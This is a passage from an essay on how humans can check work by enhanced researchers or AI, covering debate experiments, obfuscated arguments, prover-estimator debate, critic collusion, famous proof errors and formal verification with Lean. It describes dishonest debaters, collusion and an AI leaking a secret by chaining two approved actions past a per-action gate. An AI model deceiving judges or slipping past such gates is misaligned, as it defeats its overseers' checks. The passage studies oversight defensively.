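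But both experiments gave the judges two kinds of help that alignment researchers may lack. The debaters had more information than the judges but were not necessarily better at reasoning. Their quotations were also marked to show that the words appeared in the story, so no debater could invent a passage. Khan and colleagues say that without this check, a dishonest debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer was right. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that human judges tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical or concrete evidence, though the samples were small. Two researchers arguing about how a superintelligence would behave have no text to quote and no such system to examine.

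Studies without a hidden story have found smaller gains. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points with debate and fell by 1.3 points with a single adviser. Debate had a larger advantage among people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 than among sceptics, who presumably had more mistaken beliefs to correct.

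*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges in a position closer to that of a checker. The debaters were copies of a strong AI model, and the judges were members of the public with no expertise in the topics, which included supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while questioning a single adviser left it about the same (51.3 to 48.8 per cent).

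An accuracy of 57.6 per cent gives a pass-rate ratio of only about 1.4. Part of the gain may also be recovery from a low starting point, because the people who read debates began ten points below those who questioned an adviser. But each debater had only three turns of at most 100 words, and trained checkers with months to work should do better.

Carro and colleagues also tried groups of judges. When they combined votes that people had cast separately after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 43 to 62.5 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding didn't make their judgements any better than they had been after reading it. If this holds for checkers, they should vote before they talk.

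Accepting only confident verdicts also improves accuracy. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts in which the judge was less than 75 per cent confident, they kept 65 per cent of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94 per cent. A panel of checkers could likewise approve an argument only if the checkers were confident, though it would lose some good work.

An able critic can still lose a debate because the judge doesn't follow her argument. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 logic debates in which an AI judge had picked the wrong side. The judge's faulty logic caused 11 of these errors, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly. Human judges may be better at logic than that model, but an enhanced critic might have to explain a flaw using concepts that no checker has learned.

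### When the adviser is usually right

In most of these comparisons, the single adviser was wrong half the time. This gives debate an advantage, because judges who believed the adviser did no better than chance. An enhanced researcher would presumably be right much more often, and checkers would know it.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people who knew that an AI model was right most of the time but not always. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model had the right answer to three of the four. People gave their own answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked and then answered again. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, a kind of one-round debate.

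Questioning the model raised people's accuracy from about 55 to 71 per cent. They would have scored 75 per cent if they had accepted all its answers. Those who read arguments for both sides scored 73 per cent and the others 69 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, but also less willing to follow the model's answers in general, so the overall benefit was small.

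In the second study, people read long answers from a model and checked them online. Some also received research advice from the same model. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after doing their own research, even when the answers were wrong. This suggests that independent work may not protect a checker from trusting the author too much, since people who expect an answer to be right may search for support and find it.

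Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either alone. They found that the people had probably contributed knowledge that the model lacked. Checkers would have less and less knowledge that enhanced researchers lacked.

These studies tested very simple methods, in which the model's two arguments never answered each other and people spent only about seven minutes on each question. But the problem they revealed would also affect a full debate. Suppose an enhanced researcher is right 90 per cent of the time, and judges of a debate are right 84 per cent of the time, whether her conclusion is true or false. A checker who accepts everything she says will make fewer mistakes than one who follows the judges' verdicts.

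Debate may still be worth having. By Bayes' rule, a conclusion that wins its debate is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.84}{0.9 \times 0.84 + 0.1 \times 0.16} \approx 98\%$$

likely to be true. The checker who follows debates makes more mistakes overall because he rejects 16 per cent of the researcher's true conclusions, but he accepts far fewer false ones. For a decision that nobody can reverse, that may be a good trade.

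A checker without a critic has little protection against false arguments on the subjects he knows least about. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI models were as persuasive arguing for falsehoods as for truths when the listener was unsure. False arguments did relatively worse only with people already confident of the truth. The advantage of truth was also smaller for the AI models than for human persuaders. That could mean the advantage shrinks as persuaders improve, although the models may have differed from the humans in other ways.

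### Errors that neither side can find

In the debate over 1,000 steps, the critic always knew which half contained the error. But a critic may know that a conclusion is false without being able to locate the error. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that this was the main obstacle when they tested debate with people, and they had no solution.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge to find its prime factors. Two debaters argue about whether it has any factors apart from 1 and itself. The honest debater runs a standard test that can show that a number has such factors without finding them, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it has none.

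Both debaters know that at least one of those two statements is false. If the honest debater could always say which, she could keep halving the range and find a factor after about a thousand answers, but nobody knows how to find one in a feasible amount of time. So she can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about her proof that the test is reliable.

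Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work in practice. The honest debater could explain that checking her proof is much easier than factoring the number, so if nobody finds a flaw in her proof, there probably isn't one. They are more worried by debates about physics problems, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string, where the false arguments looked just like true ones. They saw no easier way to find the flaw than going over every claim.

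The judge of such a debate sees a long argument, with one debater saying that it is very probably free of errors and the other saying that it probably isn't. If the argument is sound, every step he checks is correct. If it is unsound, almost every step he checks is correct. Suppose there are 1,000 steps, and one is fatally wrong. If he checks 50 at random and never misses an error in a step he checks, he finds the flaw with probability

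$$\frac{50}{1000} = 5\%$$

The flawed argument therefore passes 95 per cent of the time. Even if every sound argument passes, the pass-rate ratio is only about 1.05.

Checking more steps gives the judge a better chance of finding the flaw, but he can also wrongly reject good steps. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that each extra check gives a true claim another chance to fail. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the judge must check 950 steps. If he wrongly rejects 1 per cent of good steps, a sound argument survives with probability $0.99^{950}$, or about 1 in 14,000. He could recheck every step he rejects, or ask a colleague to, but that takes more time and can also lead him to drop a valid objection.

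Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search thoroughly or robust enough to survive a few errors. Suppose the conclusion of a 1,000-step argument fails only if at least 100 of the steps are wrong. If it does fail, 50 random checks will find a bad step more than 99 per cent of the time. Evidence from many separate experiments may be robust in this way, but a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before is not.

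An honest author can also produce such an argument. The RSA example is unusual because a separate test shows that the conclusion is false, so the critic knows there is an error to find. A critic of an alignment argument may have no such test. If the author has made an honest mistake that neither of them can find, the critic will probably report that she looked hard and the argument seems sound.

### What an expert knows and what she can show

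Critics who are right face a related problem. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are justifiably 90 per cent confident of something much more often than they can, in a reasonable time, write an argument that would make a layperson equally confident. An expert uses concepts that shorten her argument. She trusts them partly because they have worked for her many times, and she can't derive that track record from simpler principles. To convince a layperson, she has to argue without those concepts, and the argument may become so long that even she can't be sure it has no mistakes.

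Their own honest arguments about physics grew in this way. Two of the unfinished ones already contained about 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument laid out. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure about the final points to side with the honest debater, and they thought requiring this much confidence was probably unreasonable. If an argument depends on 30 independent claims and the judge is 99 per cent sure of each, he should be only 74 per cent sure that they are all true.

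This limits how much enhanced authors and critics can help the checkers. An author may have good reason to be confident but produce nothing the checkers can reconstruct. A critic may have equally good reason to think the author is wrong and still lose the debate, because she can offer only a well-founded suspicion against the author's clear argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

One response is to make the author write out every step in a form people can check. The critic then points to one bad step, and the judge checks only that step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this lets an honest debater with limited computing power win, however much her opponent has. But the full version may be far too long to write. To save time, the author could split her claim into parts and expand only the part the critic picks, but then the critic again doesn't know which part to pick.

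In *prover-estimator debate*, which first appeared in 2025, the critic no longer has to find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, ask her only to say how likely each part is to be true. The author is the *prover*, the critic is the *estimator*, and the debate goes like this:

1. The prover states her answer, and the estimator says how likely it is to be right.
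2. The prover breaks the claim into a few smaller claims that together would establish it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. The prover chooses one of them for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They break that claim down in the same way, and continue until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

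The prover gains points if she correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error and loses points if she is wrong. Larger errors are worth more points. In the last round, the protocol compares the estimator's probability with the human verdict. In earlier rounds, it checks whether the estimator's probabilities for the smaller claims fit the estimator's probability for the claim they are meant to support.

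To see how this helps, suppose the prover offers ten smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator says that each claim is 90 per cent likely to be true and that one of them must be false, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The prover can try to win points by picking a claim at random and saying that 90 per cent is too low. Nine times in ten the claim is true and she gains 0.1 of a point, and one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. On average she gains

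$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

She can't profit from an error that she can't locate either, so hiding it no longer helps her.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can win if she knows the answers to all the smaller claims and her way of dividing the argument is *stable*. They also proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, without using much more computation than the prover, even if the argument is unstable or contains an error that neither can locate.

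An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. More exactly, if each smaller claim has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the chance that the larger claim changes must be at most $\rho\epsilon$, where $\rho$ is a fairly small number. For example, if two thirds of studies find a drug effective, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so $\rho$ is 4. If an argument needs all 1,000 of its claims to be true, a doubt of one in a thousand about each can make the conclusion certainly false, so $\rho$ is 1,000.

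Stability matters for usefulness rather than safety. If a sound argument is unstable, the estimator can defeat it by casting a little doubt on every part, and good work is lost. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this unavoidable in their protocol, because it can't distinguish sound but unstable arguments from unsound ones. They suggest that mathematical proofs may be unstable and would need a different kind of check, while conclusions from many noisy experiments may be stable. A long chain of reasoning about a superintelligence's motives would probably be more like a proof in this respect, though less exact.

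The guarantees are also less practical than they sound. They concern average results over many questions, and an institution might have only one alignment proposal to judge. The theoretical limit on the estimator's effort grows roughly eightfold with each extra claim per round, so it is reassuring only if the prover divides her argument into very few claims at a time. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires the right answers as input. AI companies might hope to train one. An enhanced researcher in that role would have to judge well how likely a claim is to be false when she can't say why, and she would have had no feedback on claims about superintelligence.

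The proof's own history gives more reason to think that able critics can find errors. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and they are now co-authors. They were outsiders from two universities, while the original work came from Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute.

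### Critics from the same small group

AI developers can give a debater an equal opponent by running a second copy of the same system, and can train both solely to win. Enhanced researchers would be harder to match and motivate in this way. The first cohort might be small and uneven, and its most able member might have no equal. Those who could challenge her might be her friends, and so less set on winning.

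Irving and colleagues considered making debate less combative by rewarding both AI debaters when both seemed honest. They rejected the idea because the debaters could then collude by telling lies that agreed with each other. Enhanced researchers might have a similar incentive to collude, even if nobody intended it. A critic who exposes a colleague's error may later need that colleague's approval. If one member's work is publicly discredited, people may also stop trusting the whole cohort, including the critic.

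This can weaken the check even if they have no secret agreement. Suppose critics find 80 per cent of fatal flaws and report them all, so 20 per cent of unsound arguments pass, and that 90 per cent of sound ones pass. A sound argument is then 4.5 times as likely to pass as an unsound one. If the critics keep quiet about half of the flaws they find, 60 per cent of unsound arguments pass and the ratio falls to 1.5. Outsiders would see critics reporting fewer errors, and might conclude that authors had become more careful.

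A critic who is completely honest may still share the author's values. Suppose both believe that humanity must build a superintelligence soon to prevent some other disaster. They may accept a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe as obviously reasonable, and so never debate it. The checkers might have objected strongly, but debate directs their attention to points where the two sides disagree.

Critics can also share blind spots. As with the panel of five readers earlier, adding more critics doesn't help with flaws that all of them miss. Enhanced researchers might have learned alignment from the same few teachers, and might even have received the same genetic changes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges was right 89.61 per cent of the time, just 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge.

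Carro and colleagues found that variety can also affect who gives way in a discussion. They told some AI judges to start from a true belief and others from a false one, then had them discuss a debate in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, they abandoned a correct answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent. AI judges with assigned beliefs are a poor model of human experts, but the result gives some support to choosing critics with different teachers and backgrounds, even if some are slightly less able.

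An institution could restore some of the conflict of interest by paying critics for each flaw they expose. Payment should depend on whether the objection survives a reply from the author and a later review by people who had no part in the debate. If critics were paid whenever the checkers agreed with them, they would profit from objections that merely seemed convincing, and sound arguments would be rejected. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI systems trained through debate, concluding that they will by default learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless someone restricts what they can do.

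Planted flaws, suggested earlier as a test of checkers, could also test the critics. Another enhanced researcher would plant an error and tell only the checkers about it. If the critics didn't report it, the checkers would know that the critics had either missed it or kept quiet. But the researcher could warn critics who were her friends, so she should come from a different cohort, trained somewhere else, and have nothing to gain from their success. The first cohort couldn't be tested this way because there would be no other cohort to supply that researcher.

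## Mathematical proof: trusted authors, hidden errors and machine checking

Mathematicians come closer than anyone else to practising independent reconstruction. They publish whole arguments, largely agree on what counts as a step, and expect a good specialist to be able to rebuild a proof from an outline. Yet false proofs have survived for years, sometimes because everyone trusted the author. Mathematicians have recently also begun to check proofs by machine, which doesn't depend on persuading any reader.

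### Kempe's four-colour proof

In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two regions sharing a border match. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood showed that one step doesn't work.

Kempe knew that every map has a region with five or fewer neighbours. He set that region aside, assumed that four colours were enough for the rest of the map, and then tried to put the region back. If its neighbours used only three colours, he could give it the fourth. If they used all four, he had to recolour part of the map to free one.

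To do this he used what mathematicians now call a *Kempe chain*, a connected patch of regions in just two colours, such as red and green. Swapping the two colours throughout the patch can't cause a clash, because all the regions around it are blue or yellow.

Kempe's argument is correct when the region has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order. If the red neighbour's red-green chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, he swaps the colours in that chain, and red becomes free. If it does reach, the chain separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so he can safely swap the colours in the blue neighbour's blue-yellow chain instead.

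The mistake is in the case of five neighbours. Suppose they are blue, red, yellow, green and red in order, with a blue-yellow chain joining the blue and yellow neighbours and a blue-green chain joining the blue and green ones. Kempe reasoned as follows:

1. The blue-yellow wall cuts off the first red neighbour from the green one, so he can swap its red-green chain and turn it green.
2. The blue-green wall cuts off the other red neighbour from the yellow one, so he can swap its red-yellow chain and turn it yellow.
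3. None of the neighbours is now red, so the region can be red.

Each swap is safe on its own, but doing both may not be. The walls can cross at a blue region, and then a green region in one chain may border a yellow region in the other. The swaps turn both regions red, so the colouring fails because two neighbours share a colour.

The monitor argument went wrong in a similar way, by treating two safeguards separately and assuming they would work together. Someone who had just followed the correct case of four neighbours might well have rebuilt Kempe's proof with the same mistake. Heawood exposed it with a map on which the swaps clash. In 1896 Charles de la Vallée-Poussin found another with only 15 regions, small enough for any of Kempe's readers to have drawn. The error probably survived partly because the theorem is true, as a computer-assisted proof showed in 1976, so nobody ever came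 across a map that needed five colours.

### Errors by authors whom everyone trusts

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, described two of his own errors in the lecture *Univalent Foundations* (2014). One was in a paper he wrote in 1992–93 about motivic cohomology, a branch of geometry. From 1993 several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work, but none noticed that a key lemma was false. Voevodsky discovered the mistake only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the paper and Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. A weaker lemma was enough for all the applications, and Voevodsky published the correction in 2006.

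Voevodsky didn't think this was an accident. He said that a technical argument "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct. An enhanced researcher with a good record could easily write arguments that meet all three conditions.

His other error lasted longer. In 1989 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem, and in 1998 Carlos Simpson gave a counterexample to it. The two authors had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply, and Voevodsky believed this until 2013. Simpson couldn't say which step of their proof was wrong, so other people couldn't tell whether the mistake was in the theorem or in the counterexample. They stopped using the theorem, but nobody challenged its authors. Simpson was much like the critic of an obfuscated argument, who has good reason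 to think there is an error but can't locate it.

Unknown authors can get a quicker and closer check. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, who was almost unknown, sent the *Annals of Mathematics* a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by no more than 70 million. Referees accepted it within three weeks, according to the newsletter of the Institute for Advanced Study (2014), and James Maynard soon reached the result by a much more elementary method. Fame doesn't always prevent careful checking. Months of checking revealed an error in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from 1993, as Bailey (2026) recounts in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*. Wiles repaired the proof with Richard Taylor.

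Both of those papers made sensational claims, so referees had a strong reason to examine every line. Voevodsky's lemma was a technical step toward another result. The main conclusion of an alignment argument would presumably get the same scrutiny as Wiles's theorem, but its supporting results might not. Mathematicians can't personally verify everything they rely on, so they tend to trust papers by people they know or in journals they respect. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck".

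### The dispute over the abc conjecture

Mathematicians have also refused to accept a trusted author's proof of the abc conjecture because they couldn't reconstruct it. The conjecture is about whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy $a + b = c$. Let $r$ be the product of the different primes that divide $a$, $b$ or $c$. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so $r$ is 30, slightly less than $c$. According to the conjecture, $c$ is rarely much larger than $r$. More exactly, for every $\epsilon > 0$, only finitely many such triples have $c > r^{1+\epsilon}$.

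In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University, a respected number theorist, announced a proof of the abc conjecture in four long papers that rely on inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which he had invented. That November Cathy O'Neil wrote in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (2012) that an argument isn't a proof until it can convince other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's job.

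Five years later, few had been convinced. Slashdot's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* quotes two number theorists on the stalemate. Brian Conrad said that nobody outside Mochizuki's circle would admit, even off the record, to being confident that the proof was complete. Frank Calegari said that mathematicians were reluctant to call it wrong because they couldn't point to a definite error.

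In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They concluded in *Why abc is still a conjecture* that there was no proof, and located the problem at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. In simplified form, let $h$ be the quantity that Mochizuki needs to limit, $D$ the quantity that is supposed to limit it, and $\ell$ a large prime. The corollary leads to the approximate inequality

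$$-\frac{h}{2\ell} \;\lesssim\; \frac{\ell+1}{4}\left(D-\frac{h}{6}\right)$$

The coefficient of $h$ is far larger on the right than on the left, so the inequality can hold only if $h/6$ is at most slightly more than $D$. The abc conjecture follows from that limit. The large coefficient comes from a sum whose terms contain the factors 1, 4, 9 and so on. Scholze and Stix argued that these factors disappear once the theory's different scales of measurement are made consistent with one another. That leaves

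$$-\frac{h}{2\ell} \;\lesssim\; \frac{\ell+1}{4}\,D-\frac{h}{2\ell}$$

Now $h$ cancels, and the inequality says only that $D$ isn't negative, which is no help.

Scholze and Stix had simplified the theory drastically to make this point. They said Mochizuki had agreed to some of the simplifications and could not explain during the week why the others were wrong. Mochizuki replied in *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix* (2018) that they had raised vague doubts without rigorous proofs. Kirti Joshi argues in his *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025) that Mochizuki failed to prove that the many structures he compares exist, and that Scholze and Stix were wrong to conclude that these structures can't exist.

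Mochizuki's papers eventually appeared in a journal where he is chief editor. The blog post *Latest on abc* called it unheard of for a major journal to publish a proof that experts still publicly considered flawed. Scholze said his judgement hadn't changed.

The proof's status was still unsettled in July 2026, when a group called Project LANA published an interim report. ZEN University had announced the project in March in *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026).

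Project LANA is trying to put IUT theory into a form that a computer can check. Many of its members could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the project is suspending judgement because its members can't yet tell whether the proof has a gap or they don't understand the theory deeply enough.

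Peter Woit, who has followed the dispute on his blog, wrote in *Various and Sundry* (2026) that the project had found a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix said there was one, though he calls this a non-expert opinion. A commenter replied with passages in which the project rejects the reason Scholze and Stix gave. The project agrees that the scales they compared are inconsistent, but thinks Mochizuki's argument doesn't depend on that comparison. It thinks the argument needs a different claim, which is not obviously false but which nobody in the project can prove. Checkers can therefore be right to stop at a step even if their explanation of the problem is mistaken.

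Mochizuki considers the disputed logic "rather simple". In *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), he describes a five-stage plan to have a computer check the theory, mainly as a way of communicating it. In April his group was early in the first stage, and its code was not ready for release.

Most mathematicians have not relied on Mochizuki's proof, which is also how they would have to treat it under a legibility requirement. This has spared them a mistake if the proof is wrong, but left them without a major theorem for 14 years if it is right. Mochizuki, like Voevodsky, had a strong reputation, but his argument was so unfamiliar that readers noticed they couldn't follow it. Readers missed the error in Voevodsky's lemma because it looked normal. People checking an enhanced researcher's work may likewise be misled more easily by passages that look routine than by her strangest ideas.

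### How a proof assistant works

Voevodsky's errors frightened him into using a *proof assistant*, a program that checks mathematical arguments. Thomas Hales, a mathematician who helped to pioneer the method, explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a formal proof is one that has passed an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. It works roughly like this:

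1. The author writes her definitions and the statement of her theorem in Lean's language, which allows only one reading of each.
2. She or an AI system writes a proof, often with the help of programs that fill in routine steps.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary inferences.
4. A relatively small program called the *kernel* tests every inference against a fixed set of rules, and rejects the proof if any of them fails.

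Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "even" means twice a whole number. The author starts with $2m$ and $2n$ and must supply a whole number that, doubled, equals their sum. If she supplies $m+n$, the kernel confirms that $2m+2n = 2(m+n)$ using a rule of arithmetic already in Lean's library. If she supplies $mn$, the proof fails regardless of her reputation or how well she explains it.

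People don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, or the programs that helped, because the kernel checks what they produce. If the kernel is correct, the pass-rate ratio for errors of inference is therefore enormous. But the kernel isn't guaranteed to be correct, and in 2026 Lean had a soundness bug that could in principle have let a false proof pass. Users can also run a proof through independently written checkers, and a public comparison of these began in April 2026, according to Lean's website. Using several checkers should help a good deal, although Knight and Leveson's experiment found that separately written programs can share mistakes.

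In 1998 Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which shops usually stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after several years the referees said they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not verify all of it. Hales therefore led a project to write a formal proof, which was finished in 2014. It took about 20 person-years of work and ran to some 500,000 lines.

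In December 2020, Scholze asked for a formal check of one of his own theorems, in a challenge he called the Liquid Tensor Experiment. He thought the theorem might be his most important so far, but he still had small doubts about the proof. Study groups around the world were reading his work on the subject, but as far as he knew, all of them had stopped before that proof. A team led by Johan Commelin checked the part that worried him within about six months and finished checking the whole proof in July 2022. Scholze said the work had helped him see what made his argument succeed, so formal checking can improve an author's understanding of a proof as well as confirm that it is correct.

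### Proofs that people can verify before they understand them

AI systems have made formal proofs much easier to produce. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean written in 11 days, according to Hales. Four days later OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The solution shows that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Linford's *AI agents solve Navier-Stokes with a checkable proof* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem, and Awan's *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) reports that they took 88 hours. OpenAI released a Lean proof with the announcement, so mathematicians didn't have to reconstruct the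 agents' reasoning to find out whether it was valid.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is even further beyond what people can read. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which misled Ramanujan about prime numbers. *Claude May Have Solved A 167-Year Math Mystery* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that leading mathematicians said the proof checked out. Garud's *KI soll berühmtestes Problem der Mathematik gelöst haben* (2026) reported that the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages if written for human readers, and that even its originator did not yet fully understand it. At 20 pages a day, reading it would take 34 years. In *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, Brumfiel (2026) asked whether anyone will ever understand it.

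A strict legibility requirement would reject this proof because nobody has reconstructed it. That would be a mistake, since machine checking catches invalid steps much better than human reconstruction does. The rule would work better if it accepted a formal proof in place of reconstructing the inferences, and required checkers to work through everything else themselves.

People could also rewrite an AI's argument so that others can follow it. For example, if an AI model generated the main ideas of a proof, a few mathematicians could verify, simplify and clarify them before publishing the result. Checkers would have to do roughly the same for an enhanced researcher, though the mathematicians would have the advantage of exact definitions and a clear test of success.

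Matthew Carter worries in *The Legibility Problem* that people may be unable to use discoveries they can't interpret, and suggests building AI systems to explain results rather than find them. He also points out that millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin although nobody fully understands how it works. They can rely on it because of long experience with patients. People can also rely on a formally proved theorem without understanding its proof, but they have to understand the theorem's statement.

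### Checking that the theorem says the right thing

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has done much to popularise Lean, gives a simple example of a misstated theorem in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. Someone might write in Lean that it has no solutions in natural numbers. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

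That mistake does little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement and the author would notice the failure. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question about algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper "came with a Lean proof" could easily think the code proved the main theorem.

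The Navier–Stokes result shows how much can depend on one condition in a theorem's statement. The September theorem allows an outside force, so settling whether a fluid can blow up without one requires a separate proof.

Just reading the statement can be a lot of work. An AI system from the company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of code contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

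That inference is sensible for a classification, because a wrong definition would probably leave out a group or describe one that doesn't exist, making the theorem false. It would be a poor inference for a safety theorem, because omitting a danger from the definition of "safe" usually makes the theorem easier to prove.

### A proof of safety that leaves out the danger

Suppose a company wants to stop an AI system from leaking a secret file. It builds a gate that compares every action the system proposes with a list $A$ of approved actions. If the proposed action $a_t$ at step $t$ is on the list, the gate carries it out. If not, the gate does nothing, and "do nothing" is also on the list. Let $e_t$ be what the gate actually does. An enhanced researcher defines safety as

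$$\text{Safe} \;:=\; \text{for every step } t,\quad e_t \in A$$

The proof has two cases. If $a_t$ is on the list, then $e_t = a_t$, so $e_t$ is on the list too. If $a_t$ is not on the list, then $e_t$ is "do nothing", which is on the list. Lean would accept this proof at once, and the result holds for every possible AI system, including one that is trying to do harm.

Now suppose the list contains "copy a file to the shared folder" and "publish the shared folder", each of which the company reasonably judged harmless. The system copies the secret file into the folder and then publishes the folder, making the secret public. Every step was on the list, so the system counted as "safe" throughout. The theorem is true and its proof has no gaps, but the definition of safety considers one action at a time, so it doesn't cover the danger of combining the two.

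A better definition would require that the secret file never become public. The researcher could not prove this for the existing gate, and she would probably find the problem when she tried. She could then forbid copying secret files to the shared folder and prove the new theorem. But the system might write the secret's contents into a new file with an innocent name. To rule that out, she would have to define what it means for one file to reveal the contents of another, perhaps in code or spread over several messages. Even a perfect definition of leaking would not cover the harm the system could do by giving users bad advice.

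At each stage, Lean can confirm that the gate has the property in the definition. Someone still has to notice which dangers the definition omits, because a person who has missed one may write a definition that is precise and readable but incomplete. To look for omissions, checkers could describe disasters before reading the proof, then test whether the definition would count each one as unsafe. They would have found the omission here if anyone had thought of combining two approved actions.

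### How much alignment work could take this form

Proof assistants suit the parts of alignment that are already mathematics or ordinary software. People could formally verify a gate, a system of passwords and permissions, or a theorem about debate. For example, Lean would have rejected the faulty proof of the main theorem in the earlier version of prover-estimator debate, and outsiders would not have had to find the error.

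They could also formalise the logical skeleton of a less exact argument. In the monitor argument, Lean would not let the author multiply the two miss rates without adding the premise

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses})$$

The assumption that the misses are independent would then appear in the list of premises, where any checker could question it. Lean can't check whether the premise is true of the actual monitors, or whether the company measured the miss rates against attacks as clever as the ones it will face.

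The hardest questions are mostly about premises like these. To prove that a superintelligence will not deceive people, a researcher would need a mathematical definition of deception that covers everything people would object to, and a model of the system and its surroundings accurate enough for the theorem to apply to them. Nobody has either. A proof about a simplified model would be useful only if somebody could show that the simplifications don't matter, which again requires evidence and judgement.

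Trying to formalise everything quickly could make matters worse. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by seven specialists in formal proof, warns that a badly managed effort to formalise mathematics would waste resources and probably do lasting damage. Poor definitions would be more dangerous in alignment, because later researchers might build on a formal version of "harm" or "consent" without checking what it left out.

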